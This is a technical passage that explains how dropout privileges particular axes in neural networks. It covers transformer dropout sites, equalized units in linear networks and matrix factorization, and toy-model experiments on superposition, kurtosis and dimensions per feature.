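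Later versions of nested dropout kept the ordering. *Ordering Dimensions with Nested Dropout Normalizing Flows* (Bekasov, 2020) applies the method to normalizing flows, which are invertible generative models. *Variational Nested Dropout* (Cui, Mao and colleagues, 2021) lets the network learn the distribution of the masks instead of fixing it in advance, as earlier versions did.

### Where dropout acts in a transformer

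A transformer, the architecture behind most language models, represents text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has a vector in the residual stream. Attention blocks move information between tokens, and MLP blocks, which are small networks with one hidden layer of neurons, process each token's vector separately. Dropout can act at several points in a transformer, and the dropout rate alone does not determine which axes it singles out.

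**Embeddings.** The embedding is the vector with which a token enters the residual stream. Ordinary dropout removes individual coordinates of this vector, so it singles out the coordinate axes of the stream. Later layers can still add to a removed coordinate, but the embedding contributes nothing to it during that training step. Removing a token's entire embedding singles out no axis, because all its coordinates are kept or removed together.

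**Attention weights.** An attention block has several parallel heads. For each token, a head computes a weighted average of the value vectors of the tokens it attends to. Dropout on an attention weight removes one token's whole value vector from that average. If the weight is a and the value vector is v, the noise is v times a random number with variance λa². The noise points along v in any coordinate system, so any rotation of the value vectors within a head passes the test. This form of dropout acts on links between tokens, not on feature coordinates, but it does treat the heads as separate, since each has its own draws.

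**Block outputs.** Dropout can zero individual coordinates of an attention or MLP block's output before the block adds it to the residual stream. This singles out the stream's coordinate axes, which are the same in every layer. It disturbs only what the block is adding, so information that earlier blocks wrote stays intact.

Dropout after the MLP's activation function removes individual neurons, so it singles out the neuron axes, which the activation function already privileges. The noise then passes through the output weights into the residual stream. It does not single out the stream's coordinates, for the same reason that dropout on a layer's input does not single out the layer's output axes.

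Dropping a whole attention head multiplies its entire output by one random number. As with blocks of units, rotating the output within the head doesn't change the effect of dropout. This kind of dropout therefore singles out each head as a group, but no individual axis within it.

Dropping a whole layer multiplies everything it would add to the residual stream by a single number. This scaling has the same effect however the stream is rotated, so this form of dropout doesn't single out any feature axis, either in the stream or among the neurons. It may still change how the network divides work between layers.

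Two models with the same dropout rate can therefore differ in whether dropout singles out feature coordinates. Dropout applied only to attention weights singles out none, while dropout applied only to block outputs singles them out throughout the residual stream.

The table lists what each random number multiplies, the noise that results, and what the noise singles out.

| Method or site | One random number multiplies | Resulting noise | Singled out |
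|---|---|---|---|
| Bernoulli dropout | One unit | Independent; units vanish | Units |
| Gaussian dropout | One unit | Independent; same covariance | Units |
| DropConnect | One weight | Independent across outputs | Input and output units |
| SpatialDropout | One channel's whole map | Same at every position | Channels, not positions |
| DropBlock, separate masks | A region of one channel | Same within the region | Channels and positions |
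| DropBlock, shared mask | A region of all channels | Same across channels | Positions only |
| Dropout of unit blocks | A block of units | Same within the block | Blocks, not units inside them |
| Nested dropout | None singly; one cut-off sets the whole mask | Later units vanish more often | Units and their order |
| Embeddings, block outputs | One coordinate of a token's vector | Independent across coordinates | Residual stream coordinates |
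| MLP activations | One neuron | Independent across neurons | MLP neurons |
| Attention weights | One link between tokens in one head | Along the value vector | Links and heads; no feature coordinates |
| Whole heads | One head's output | Along the head's output | Heads; no feature coordinates |
| Whole layers | One layer's output | Along the layer's output | Layers; no feature coordinates |

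## Equal hidden units in linear networks and matrix factorization

When a linear layer stores two features of unequal strength, dropout raises the loss less if the layer spreads them over its units than if it gives each feature its own unit. Mianjy and colleagues built a theory of whole networks on this fact. For linear networks with one hidden layer, they worked out what dropout adds to the loss, which weights minimize the total, and when training finds them. Hardly anyone uses such networks in practice, but they isolate the effect of dropout, because the rest of their loss is the same for every orientation of the hidden layer.

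### The penalty, unit by unit

Let unit i have incoming weights vᵢ and outgoing weights uᵢ. For an input x, its activation is vᵢ·x, and it adds (vᵢ·x)uᵢ to the output. If uᵢ and vᵢ are the columns of matrices U and V, the network computes UVᵀx. The network is trained to minimize the average squared error between its output and a target y = Mx, where M is a fixed matrix. The inputs are whitened, so each coordinate has mean square 1 and the products of different coordinates average to zero.

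Dropout leaves the average output unchanged. The expected squared distance between a random quantity and a target equals the squared distance from its average to the target, plus its variance, so dropout adds exactly the variance of the output. By the earlier formula for the variance of a readout, unit i contributes λ(vᵢ·x)²‖uᵢ‖². Averaging over whitened inputs turns (vᵢ·x)² into ‖vᵢ‖², so the expected loss is

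‖M − UVᵀ‖² + λ(‖u₁‖²‖v₁‖² + … + ‖uₘ‖²‖vₘ‖²)

where the first term is the sum of the squared entries of M − UVᵀ. That term depends only on the overall map. The second is the dropout penalty, and it depends on how the units divide the map among themselves.

Let nᵢ = ‖uᵢ‖‖vᵢ‖ be the norm product of unit i. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

n₁² + … + nₘ² ≥ (n₁ + … + nₘ)² / m

with equality only when all the norm products are the same. Norm products of 3 and 1 give a sum of squares of 10, for example, while 2 and 2 give 8. For a fixed total, then, the penalty is smallest when the units are equal, and Mianjy and colleagues call a network in this state equalized. The inequality alone doesn't say whether a network can get there without changing its output.

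### Rotating a layer until its units are equal

The simplest case is a network with tied weights, where uᵢ = vᵢ. It is structured like an autoencoder, but its target is Mx rather than x. Each norm product is ‖uᵢ‖², so their total is the sum of the squared weights, and rotating the hidden layer does not change it. Because the total is fixed, any rotation that makes the products equal gives the lowest penalty that rotating those weights can achieve.

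Mianjy and colleagues prove that such a rotation always exists by constructing it one unit at a time. The diagonal of UᵀU contains the squared norms of the units. A direction that mixes all the eigenvectors of UᵀU equally gives a unit whose squared norm equals the average. The remaining m − 1 dimensions have the same average, so repeating this step there gives every unit the same squared norm.

With untied weights, rotation can change the total of the norm products as well as its distribution across units, so equal norm products do not guarantee the lowest penalty. Take two units with diagonal matrices U = diag(2, 1) and V = diag(½, 1). Both norm products are 1 and the penalty is 2λ. A 45-degree rotation leaves the map unchanged but raises both norm products to 1.25 and the penalty to 3.125λ.

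The theorem for untied weights is accordingly weaker. For any weights, there is another pair of weight matrices that computes the same map and can be rotated to reach the lowest penalty. This pair comes from splitting each singular value of the map evenly between incoming and outgoing weights. The lowest penalty is λ/m times the square of the map's nuclear norm, the sum of its singular values. Every global optimum of the dropout loss is equalized and has this penalty.

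### Two units and two unequal features

Suppose the target is M = diag(3, 1), which multiplies one input coordinate (the strong feature) by 3 and the other (the weak feature) by 1. The network has two hidden units and tied weights.

If each unit takes one feature, the squared norms are 3 and 1, and the penalty is 9λ + λ = 10λ. Rotating the layer by 45 degrees makes both squared norms 2 and lowers the penalty to 8λ without changing the output.

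The network can lower the total loss further by falling short of the target. Let s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … be the eigenvalues of M, here 3 and 1. Mianjy and colleagues prove that the best map keeps the directions of the largest ρ eigenvalues, subtracts the same amount t from each of these eigenvalues, and sets the rest to zero, where

t = λ(s₁ + … + s_ρ) / (m + λρ)

and ρ is the largest number for which the smallest eigenvalue kept is still greater than t. At p = 0.25, λ is ⅓ and t is 0.5. At p = 0.5, λ is 1 and keeping both eigenvalues would give t = 1, which leaves nothing of the weak feature. The table gives the resulting maps, with one choice of signs for the weights.

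| Dropout rate | Strong feature | Weak feature | Weights of unit 1 | Weights of unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 0 | 3 | 1 | (1.22, 0.71) | (1.22, −0.71) |
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 0.5 | (1.12, 0.50) | (1.12, −0.50) |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

At every dropout rate above 0 and below 0.5, both units respond to both features, and each feature lies along a diagonal of the activation space. Dropout therefore privileges the unit axes but turns them away from the principal directions of the data, whereas nested dropout aligns them with those directions. At p = 0.5 each unit responds to a single feature, but only because the layer no longer represents the weak feature and both units represent the strong one.

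Dropout removes the weak feature only because both units can share the strong one. If each unit had to represent only its own feature, the best map would divide both eigenvalues by 1 + λ, giving 1.5 and 0.5 at p = 0.5, and no dropout rate below 1 would remove either feature. The total loss would then be 5, compared with 4 when both units represent the strong feature.

This example fits poorly with the idea that dropout prevents co-adaptation. In the solution at p = 0.25, when the input has only the strong feature, at strength 1, the output for the weak feature should be zero. Unit 1 adds 0.56 to that output and unit 2 adds −0.56, so the two errors cancel. Srivastava and colleagues hoped dropout would break up this kind of arrangement, but in this network it is part of the optimum, because keeping the two features apart would give a higher loss.

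### Whether training finds the equalized solution

For tied weights, Mianjy and colleagues prove that every local minimum is equalized, not just the global one, however small the dropout rate. This matters for training because gradient descent may not reach the global minimum. If two units have different norms, a slight rotation in their plane moves some weight from the larger to the smaller. That lowers the penalty without changing the rest of the loss, so weights with unequal units can't be at a local minimum. Points with unequal units where the gradient is zero are saddle points from which the loss curves downward in some direction, and stochastic gradient descent can generally escape them.

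An equalized local minimum could still be a poor one. They rule this out when

λ < m·sₘ / (s₁ + … + sₘ − m·sₘ)

For diag(3, 1) this requires λ < 1, or p < 0.5, which is exactly the range in which the optimum keeps both features. The two ranges always match, because the condition is a rearrangement of the requirement that all m eigenvalues survive. The guarantee therefore no longer applies once dropout starts to remove features. It also never applies to a layer with more units than M has nonzero eigenvalues, because sₘ is then zero. Mianjy and colleagues say that the condition is sufficient and that they don't know whether it is necessary.

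Their simulations suggest that training often does better than the theorems guarantee. They trained networks with 80 inputs, 20 or 80 hidden units, 120 outputs and untied weights, at dropout strengths of 0.1, 0.5 and 1. Averaged over 50 runs, the loss converged to the calculated optimum and the norm products became equal, with faster convergence at higher dropout strengths.

At very small dropout rates, the minimum is still equalized in principle, but the slope toward it is so slight that training may stop long before the layer gets there. In the two-unit example, the aligned and equalized arrangements differ by 2λ, which is about 0.002 at p = 0.001.

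### What equal norms leave open

With two units and unequal eigenvalues, equalization fixes the weights up to swapping the units and flipping their signs. Rotations of an m-dimensional space have m(m − 1)/2 independent angles, and making m norms equal imposes only m − 1 conditions, so larger layers usually have (m − 1)(m − 2)/2 free angles, which is one for three units and 36 for ten. If all the eigenvalues are equal and there are as many units as eigenvalues, every rotation is equalized, and giving each feature its own unit is as good as any other arrangement.

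The remaining freedom can decide whether units have clear meanings. Consider the target diag(3, 1) again, now with six tied units and p = 0.5. The formula gives t = 0.5, so the best map has eigenvalues 2.5 and 0.5, and each unit has a squared norm of 0.5. Here are two ways to build it:

- Five units respond only to the strong feature and one responds only to the weak one.
- All six respond to both, with weights (0.65, 0.29) for three units and (0.65, −0.29) for the other three.

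Both arrangements compute the same map with the same penalty, 1.5, so both are global optima. Every unit has a single meaning in one arrangement and is polysemantic in the other. The single-meaning arrangement is exact only because 2.5 and 0.5 are both whole multiples of 0.5. For most targets and dropout rates, some units have to mix features, though in a wide layer only a few need to.

So the conclusion that dropout turns units away from the principal directions holds strictly for narrow layers, with no more units than features, and for features of unequal strength. When a linear network has more units than features, dropout does not favor units that mix principal directions over units that each align with one. Mianjy and colleagues describe a rotation, for layers whose width is a power of two, that spreads every principal direction evenly over all the units. This rotation is a convenient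 way to calculate an optimum, but the loss does not favor it over other optima.

### Rank, and why width weakens the penalty

The same mathematics applies to matrix factorization, which approximates a large table of data, such as users' film ratings, by a product UVᵀ of two narrower matrices. Each column of U, together with the matching column of V, acts as a hidden unit. In *Dropout as a Low-Rank Regularizer for Matrix Factorization*, Cavazza, Morerio and colleagues (2017) drop these column pairs at random and obtain the penalty derived above.

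They were interested in rank, the number of nonzero singular values. Statisticians often penalize the nuclear norm to get a low-rank approximation, because this pushes small singular values to zero. The dropout penalty resembles a nuclear norm penalty, but adding weaker copies shrinks it, as with dropout of unit blocks. Replacing every column with two copies of itself, each divided by √2, leaves UVᵀ unchanged and halves the penalty. *An Analysis of Dropout for Matrix Factorization* (2017) concludes that dropout at a fixed rate does not limit the size of the factorization.

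Cavazza and colleagues close the loophole by making λ grow in proportion to the number of columns. The optimal product is then the same as with a squared nuclear norm penalty. But if the probability of keeping a column is 0.9 when there is only one, it falls to about 0.05 when there are 160. Mianjy and colleagues object that nobody uses dropout this way, and they keep both the dropout rate and the width fixed.

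Fixed-rate dropout favours low rank in one account and barely affects rank in the other, mainly because the two differ in layer width. In both, the strength of the nuclear norm penalty is λ/m, so a fixed rate has a strong effect in a narrow layer and a weak one in a wide layer. For the target diag(3, 1) at p = 0.5, the formula for t shows how quickly the effect fades as the layer widens.

| Width | Strong feature | Weak feature |
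|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| 20 | 2.82 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 2.96 | 0.96 |

Cavazza and colleagues saw the same thing in a simulation. They added noise to a 100 × 100 matrix of rank 10 and factorized it with dropout, keeping each column with probability 0.9. At a fixed rate, dropout had little effect on the rank of the result. When they adjusted the rate to the width, dropout recovered the rank of the noise-free matrix.

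Real data give some support to the λ/m rule. Arora, Bartlett and colleagues (2020), in *Dropout: Explicit Forms and Capacity Control*, predicted missing film ratings in the MovieLens dataset, which has 10 million ratings of 11,000 films by 72,000 users. They tried four dropout rates, from 0.1 to 0.4, at five widths. The best rate was 0.1 with 30 columns, 0.3 with 70 and 110, and 0.4 with 150 and 190. Converted to λ/m, these best settings all lie between 0.0035 and 0.0061, although the width grows more than sixfold. This is a rough check because only four rates were tried, but the best rate rises with width, as the theory predicts.

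In a wide layer, the penalty is still much lower when many units share the map than when only a few carry it, but moderate inequality among the units barely raises it. With 100 units and the unshrunk map diag(3, 1), the penalty is 10λ if each feature has one unit and the other 98 are idle, compared with 0.16λ if all units have equal norms. If half of the units have norm products three times as large as the other half, the penalty is 0.2λ, only 0.04λ above the minimum. In a layer of two units, the same imbalance raises the penalty by 2λ.

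### More than one hidden layer

Mianjy and Arora (2019), in *On Dropout and Nuclear Norm Regularization*, extend the analysis to linear networks with dropout on every hidden layer. The noise from one layer now passes through the masks of the next, so the penalty also has terms in λ², λ³ and so on. They prove that for whitened inputs it is never smaller than ν times the squared nuclear norm of the whole map. With k hidden layers of widths m₁ to mₖ, their formula for ν multiplies out to

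ν = (1 + λ/m₁)(1 + λ/m₂)…(1 + λ/mₖ) − 1

With one hidden layer, ν is λ/m. It rises with the dropout rate and the number of layers and falls with width. At p = 0.5, ν is about 0.03 for three hidden layers of 100 units, compared with 0.01 for a single layer.

A network reaches this lower bound only if it is equalized in a stricter sense, in which every combination of units from different layers carries an equal share of the map. Mianjy and Arora show that this is possible for any rank-one map but leave open whether it is possible for every map. This leaves a gap in the argument, because the rotation theorem supplied the corresponding step only for one hidden layer.

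They can describe the optimum completely only when the gap between the target's two largest singular values is at least 1/ν times the second. In the three-layer example, the largest would have to be about 34 times the second. When the condition holds, the best map under dropout keeps only the direction with the largest singular value.

Networks with a single output always meet the condition, because their map has only one singular value. Dropout then only divides the solution by 1 + ν, which Arora, Bartlett and colleagues do not consider useful regularization. But dropout still affects the units. Mianjy and Arora trained such a network with five hidden layers of five units each, and it soon came close to the equalized state and stayed there.

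Their simulations also show that higher dropout rates shrink the singular values more and remove more of them. The remaining values shrink by different amounts, whereas a nuclear norm penalty would shrink them all by the same amount. The lower bound therefore probably does not fully explain the shrinkage for maps of higher rank.

### Which steps survive a ReLU

The derivation of the penalty needs a squared loss and a linear output, but not a linear hidden layer. Arora, Bartlett and colleagues show that for one hidden layer of ReLU units, dropout adds exactly

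λ(‖u₁‖²a₁² + … + ‖uₘ‖²aₘ²)

where aᵢ² is the mean squared activation of unit i over the training data. The norm product has become ‖uᵢ‖aᵢ, which we can call the unit's contribution. For other losses, the approximation by Wei and colleagues puts half the curvature of the loss in place of ‖uᵢ‖². Cauchy–Schwarz still applies too, so for a given total, equal contributions have the lowest penalty.

The argument does not carry over to ReLU networks, because rotating a ReLU layer changes what the network computes. In the two-unit example, the 45-degree arrangement had weights of (1.22, 0.71) and (1.22, −0.71). With ReLU units and an input that has only the weak feature, at strength 1, the second unit's weighted sum is negative, so its activation is zero. The output is then (0.87, 0.5) instead of (0, 1), a squared error of 1. Rotation lowers the total loss only if it reduces the penalty by more than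 it adds in errors of this kind, which depends on the dropout rate and on how often each feature occurs.

Several results depend on this step. Without it, there is no guarantee that an optimum is equalized, or that every local minimum is. The formula for t no longer gives the best map, and the penalty is no longer tied to the nuclear norm, since both results rely on choosing freely among all the weights that compute the same linear map. Changing the loss invalidates less. If a linear hidden layer feeds a classifier, for example, the layer can still be rotated without changing the function the network computes, and only the exact form of the penalty no longer holds.

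A ReLU layer can still copy units. Suppose two units have contributions of 3 and 1, for a penalty of 10λ, and the layer gains two more units. The network can replace the first unit with three copies, each with a third of its outgoing weights. All four contributions are then 1 and the penalty is 4λ, the lowest possible for four units with the same total contribution. The output is the same for every input, and no unit has started to represent a second feature. A nonlinear layer with spare units can therefore equalize contributions by duplicating strong features instead of mixing them with weak ones. Experiments with ReLU autoencoders and studies of neurons that cluster on shared directions can test how far trained networks do either.

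Arora, Bartlett and colleagues measured how equal the contributions become. They trained networks with one hidden layer to tell handwritten 4s from 7s, at dropout rates of 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. Their measure divides the sum of the contributions by √m times the square root of the sum of their squares. It equals 1 when all units contribute equally and 1/√m when only one unit contributes. Higher dropout rates brought it closer to 1, and the effect was weaker in wider networks, as the linear theory would suggest. Networks trained without dropout also tended towards equal contributions, so attributing all of the equality to dropout would overstate its effect.

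They present this as evidence that dropout breaks up co-adaptation, against an earlier claim by Helmbold and Long. It is good evidence that dropout evens out contributions, but units can contribute equally and still be co-adapted in the original sense. The two-unit network at p = 0.25 would score a perfect 1 on this measure, although its units work only by cancelling each other's errors.

All these results concern the expected loss, so they leave out the effect of the noise that dropout adds to the weight updates. Wei and colleagues call that effect implicit and the penalty explicit, although Mianjy and colleagues use "implicit bias" in their paper's title. Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, estimate the combined effect in deep nonlinear networks from the trained weights. If training in effect minimizes the loss plus some penalty,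 their gradients must cancel at the weights where training settles. The researchers choose a form for the penalty and fit its strength so that the gradients cancel as nearly as possible.

Applied to dropout, Rudoler and colleagues' method estimates an equivalent penalty on the sum of the squared weights, whose strength varies with the dropout rate and the architecture. This estimate can show how strongly dropout restrains a network, but not whether dropout evens out the units or turns them in any direction, because the penalty is ordinary weight decay, which doesn't depend on either. Detecting equalization would require a penalty term that depends on the individual units, such as ‖uᵢ‖²aᵢ². The method can fit several candidate penalties at once, but Rudoler and colleagues warn that the estimates become unstable when the candidates have similar gradients.

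## Where small autoencoders put their features under dropout

A small autoencoder from *Toy Models of Superposition* has a linear hidden layer and a ReLU only at the output. We can rotate its hidden layer freely, as in the linear networks, but it can store more features than it has hidden units. Two informal experiments in 2023 tested how dropout affects where this autoencoder puts its features.

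### The ReLU-output model

The input x is a list of n synthetic features. Each is zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and is otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The hidden layer has m units, fewer than n. Elhage and colleagues call the network the ReLU-output model:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W, written Wᵢ, is the direction in which the network stores feature i. The network reconstructs each feature by projecting onto the same direction, adding a bias from the list b, and applying the ReLU. Training minimizes the squared error of each output, weighted by a number called the feature's importance.

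Rotating the hidden layer replaces W with QW, but WᵀQᵀQW = WᵀW, so neither the output nor the loss changes. The ReLU acts on the n outputs, so it singles out the features but no axis of the hidden layer. Dropout on the hidden layer changes the output to ReLU(WᵀDWx + b), and the random multipliers in D make the hidden units' axes special, as dropout does in any linear layer.

Without dropout, what the network learns depends on how sparse the features are. Elhage and colleagues trained it to store five features of decreasing importance in two units. When every feature is always present, it gives the two most important features perpendicular directions and leaves out the other three. When features are sparser, it forms antipodal pairs, in which two features have opposite directions. If only the first feature of a pair is present, at strength 1, the second feature's reading is −1, and the ReLU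 sets it to zero. The pair therefore causes errors only when both features are present. Two perpendicular pairs fit four features into two units.

When features are sparser still, all five fit as the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so if the weight vectors have length 1, a feature at strength 1 produces a reading of 0.31 for each of its two neighbours. The ReLU alone cannot remove these readings because they are positive, so the network learns a negative bias to cancel them and lengthens its weight vectors to compensate. For example, with a squared length of 1.45 and a bias of −0.45, a feature at strength 1 comes out as 1 and its neighbours as 0.

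### Two experiments with dropout

An experiment posted on the LessWrong forum gave all features equal importance. Its author trained many networks with two hidden units, took the feature with the longest weight vector in each, and plotted that vector's direction. Without dropout, the directions were spread evenly around the circle, so the optimizer and the rest of the training setup did not favor the axes on their own.

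When each feature was present 20% of the time, low dropout rates pushed the feature directions away from the axes, while rates above about 50% aligned them with the axes. Wider hidden layers also showed alignment at high rates, both in the plotted directions and in the weights. Dropout had little or no effect on the orientation of dense features, which are present most of the time.

Edoardo Pona ran the second experiment at a research hackathon and described it in *Superposition and Dropout* (2023). He stored 5 features in 2 units and 20 features in 5 units, mostly with decreasing feature importances. With dropout, the features in the two-unit network lined up with the axes. This network still stored more features as sparsity increased, but at most in antipodal pairs, even where the network without dropout formed a pentagon. Dropout also reduced superposition in the five-unit networks when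 features were sparse.

| | Orientation experiment | Pona |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Two hidden units, then wider layers | 5 features in 2 units; 20 in 5 |
| Importances | Equal | Mostly decreasing |
| Dropout rates | A range, on both sides of 0.5 | 0.4 and 0.15 |
| Orientation | Off the axes at low rates, on them above about 0.5 | On the axes |
| Superposition | Usually less, with exceptions at low rates | Less, except with dense features of unequal importance |

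Both experiments show that dropout can align features with units, but their results conflict at rates below 50%. Pona found alignment at a rate where the other experiment suggests there should be little or none. One clear difference is that the importances were equal in the first experiment and mostly decreasing in the second. Both authors varied sparsity, but neither reports how the orientation changes when only the importances change, so we can't tell from these results whether the importances explain the conflict.

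Difficulty in training could also have caused the disagreement. Elhage and colleagues warn that a network with two hidden units is easy to draw but very hard to train. To get clean results, they trained each network several times and kept the version with the lowest loss. Neither forum post describes doing this, so some of their networks may have been stuck in poor arrangements.

### Why the rate might reverse the effect

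Neither post explains why features would avoid the axes at low dropout rates and align with them at high ones. We can look for a reason by calculating the loss for two perpendicular antipodal pairs in two units, first with the pairs on the axes and then with both rotated by 45 degrees. Suppose there is no bias and each weight vector has squared length 1 − p, so that after rescaling, an aligned feature whose unit survives has the correct strength in the output.

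If one feature is present at strength 1, the expected squared error is p in both arrangements. In the earlier example with two features and no antipodal partners, the diagonal arrangement had an advantage because the ReLU removed negative leaks. That advantage disappears here because a negative leak into one feature is a positive leak into its partner.

Features that occur together break the tie. Suppose one feature from each pair is present, at strengths 1 and ½, and p is 0.1. The expected error is 0.125 with the pairs on the axes and 0.103 with them on the diagonals. Even a slight turn away from the axes lowers the error when two such features are present. This agrees with the orientation experiment at low dropout rates. It also resembles the off-axis solutions of narrow linear networks, although those depended on features of unequal strength.

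A positive bias has the opposite effect. When dropout removes a feature's unit, the output is just the bias, and a value somewhat above zero is a better guess than zero. This helps more at higher dropout rates. Pona also notes that dropout shifts part of each feature's representation from the weights to the biases. But a positive bias adds to any leak that reaches an absent feature. Suppose one feature is present at strength 1, p is 0.5, every bias is 0.1, and a surviving aligned feature has a reading of 0.9 before the bias is added. The expected error is then 0.43 on the axes and 0.47 on the diagonals.

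Low dropout rates, with small biases, could therefore favour the diagonals, and high rates, with larger biases, could favour the axes. This might explain the reversal, but it is unconfirmed. The calculation fixes the arrangement at two antipodal pairs, while training can change the number of stored features and the angles between them. Recording the biases at each dropout rate, or training the network with its biases fixed at zero, would test the explanation.

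The effect is absent with dense features because, when most features are present, the outputs are usually above zero and the ReLU seldom changes them. The network then behaves much like the earlier linear example, in which two equal features gave the same expected loss at every orientation.

*The Spotlight Resonance Method* describes autoencoders whose activation functions singled out certain directions. Activations lined up with these directions in larger networks but avoided them in some small ones. Although dropout was not the cause, the result shows that breaking rotation symmetry can move activations either toward the special directions or away from them.

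### The chance that a feature escapes dropout

Pona proposes a simpler reason why dropout reduces superposition. If a feature is spread across n units, the probability that dropout removes none of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. At p = 0.4, this probability is 60% for one unit, 36% for two and 8% for five. A feature that uses fewer units is therefore more likely to keep all of them.

The formula is correct, but it counts losing one unit out of five as losing the whole feature. The probability of losing all n units is pⁿ. With p = 0.4, this is 40% for one unit, 16% for two and 1% for five. If a feature is spread equally across n units, the noise in the feature's own reading has variance λ/n, which also falls as n grows. Spreading therefore makes small disturbances more common and complete losses rarer. Which effect matters more depends on how the network reads the feature and how much the disturbance changes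 the readings of other features.

The argument also predicts alignment at every dropout rate, but the orientation experiment showed the opposite at low rates. It doesn't directly explain a reduction in superposition either, because spreading a feature across units is different from packing features closely together. For example, two features on the perpendicular diagonals of a two-unit layer each use both units without being in superposition. An antipodal pair on one axis is in superposition but uses only one unit.

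Alignment can also limit superposition. A layer with m units has m axes, each with two ends, so at most 2m features can have separate axis-aligned directions. In a two-unit layer, the fifth feature of the pentagon must therefore leave the axes or share a direction. If dropout favours the axes strongly enough, we should expect superposition to go no further than antipodal pairs, which is what Pona found. Each unit then represents two features, one with positive activations and one with negative, so a unit can have more than one meaning even when the features are aligned with the axes.

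In a comment on his post, Pona gives a second explanation, that dropout varies the direction in which a feature is stored, so features cannot be packed as tightly. For example, suppose a feature in the pentagon lies on the first unit's axis, with the weights and bias given above. Without dropout, the bias exactly cancels the 0.45 reading that the feature produces for each neighbour. At p = 0.4, rescaling raises that reading to 0.75 whenever the unit is kept, leaving a false signal of 0.30. A more negative bias would remove the false signal but also suppress more of the real signals. Antipodal pairs on the axes avoid the problem, because rescaling only makes a negative reading more negative.

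### When dropout seems to add superposition

Pona found one exception, which occurred when features were dense and differed in importance. Dropout then made the network weakly store some of the less important features that it would otherwise have left out. He saw the same effect in a linear version of the model. He attributes this to dropout disturbing the important features' own directions, which makes interference from other features less harmful.

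Another possible cause is that the inputs are never negative. A feature that is always present and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 has an average of ½, so a unit that stores it also has a nonzero average activation. Dropout noise grows with the square of the activation, so much of the noise comes from this average, even though the bias could supply the same constant without noise. If the unit also stores a second feature with a negative weight, the two averages partly cancel and the noise falls.

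If one linear unit at p = 0.4 stores only the important feature, the lowest possible expected error is 73% of that feature's variance. Adding an unimportant feature, with a weight about −0.55 times the important feature's weight, lowers this to 61%, because the reduction in noise outweighs the interference between the two features. When all features are equally important, the network can cancel their averages without this drawback, because many mixtures of dense features are equally good to store. This would explain why Pona saw the exception only with unequal importances.

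If this is the cause, the extra directions help reduce noise but may not preserve more information. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, counts overlapping directions as superposition only if a stated decoder can recover the features. By that definition, weak weights on extra features alone do not establish that dropout increased superposition.

### Kurtosis as a test for special axes

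Drawings can show alignment in two dimensions, but wider layers need a numerical test. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage and colleagues use kurtosis, which measures how much of a distribution's spread comes from extreme values. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, which some researchers subtract to get excess kurtosis.

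The test computes the kurtosis of the coordinates of each activation vector and averages it over many inputs. If features lie in random directions in a high-dimensional space, their coordinates look like draws from a normal distribution, and so do the coordinates of their sum, so the average kurtosis should be close to 3. If features lie along the axes and only a few are present, most coordinates are near zero and a few are large, which makes the kurtosis high. For example, a vector with one nonzero coordinate out of 100 has a kurtosis of 98.

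Elhage and colleagues checked the kurtosis test by randomly rotating activations with a high kurtosis, which lowered the kurtosis almost exactly to 3. They point out that a kurtosis above 3 implies a privileged basis, but a kurtosis of 3 does not rule one out. Features whose strengths are normally distributed would also give 3, even if they were perfectly aligned with the basis.

*adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* compares optimizers by excess kurtosis, which rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with stochastic gradient descent. Such figures are comparable only if kurtosis is calculated the same way. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, by He, Noci and colleagues, calculates it over the overall activation size of each neuron instead of over the coordinates of a single vector.

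A commenter on the orientation experiment reported that kurtosis rose with the dropout rate in the ReLU-output model. This supports alignment, but the usual baseline of 3 does not apply to such small layers. Two different numbers always have a kurtosis of exactly 1, so kurtosis cannot detect alignment in a two-unit layer. With five units, coordinates drawn from a normal distribution have an average kurtosis of 2, and a vector with a single nonzero coordinate has a kurtosis of only 3.25. A better baseline for a small layer is the kurtosis of the same activations after random rotations.

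Kurtosis should fall when features avoid the axes, because their coordinates become more equal in size. For example, the vector (½, −½, ½, −½) has a kurtosis of 1. A steady rise in kurtosis would therefore not match the orientation experiment, which found avoidance first and alignment later. Measuring kurtosis in wider layers at many low dropout rates, and comparing each value with that of randomly rotated activations, would show whether features avoid the axes there too.

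### Dimensions per feature

Both experiments measured superposition with a quantity from *Toy Models of Superposition* called dimensions per feature:

D* = m / ‖W‖²

where ‖W‖² is the sum of all the squared weights. Elhage and colleagues observed that a weight vector's squared length is about 1 if the network represents the feature and about 0 if it does not, so the sum roughly counts the represented features. For antipodal pairs that fill the layer, D* is ½.

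Dropout changes the length of the weight vectors, so D*, the number of units divided by the total squared length, can change even when the packing of features doesn't. For a feature with its own axis and no interference, the loss is lowest when the squared length is 1/(1 + λ), which equals 1 − p. Ten features in antipodal pairs across five units normally have a total squared length of 10, giving a D* of 0.5. At p = 0.4, each squared length shrinks to 0.6 and D* rises to 0.83, although the features are packed exactly as before. With only five features, one per unit, D* would be 1.67, even though each feature occupies only one dimension.

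This shrinkage depends on the software scaling up the surviving units, as PyTorch does. Without that rescaling, the best squared length for an aligned feature is 1 at any dropout rate. Neither forum post mentions rescaling, which makes their values of D* harder to interpret.

Pona found that with dense features, D* was lower under dropout, which seemed to indicate more superposition than his other plots did. He suspected that the measure handles partly represented features badly. It counts two features with squared lengths of ½ as one complete feature, whatever the angle between them. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) also object that multiplying all the weights by a constant changes the measure's value. They count features with a sparse autoencoder instead.

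Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, give a reason to expect a real increase in D*. They calculate that an ideal code needs about 1 − S dimensions per feature and find that this fits the curve for the ReLU-output model without dropout. They also estimate that dropout multiplies the amount of information a layer can reliably carry by 1 − p. Together, these estimates imply that D* should rise by a factor of 1/(1 − p). Shrinking weights would raise it by the same factor, so we can't tell from a higher D* alone whether the layer lost capacity or the weight length changed.

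Elhage and colleagues define another measure that avoids part of this problem. The dimensionality of feature i is

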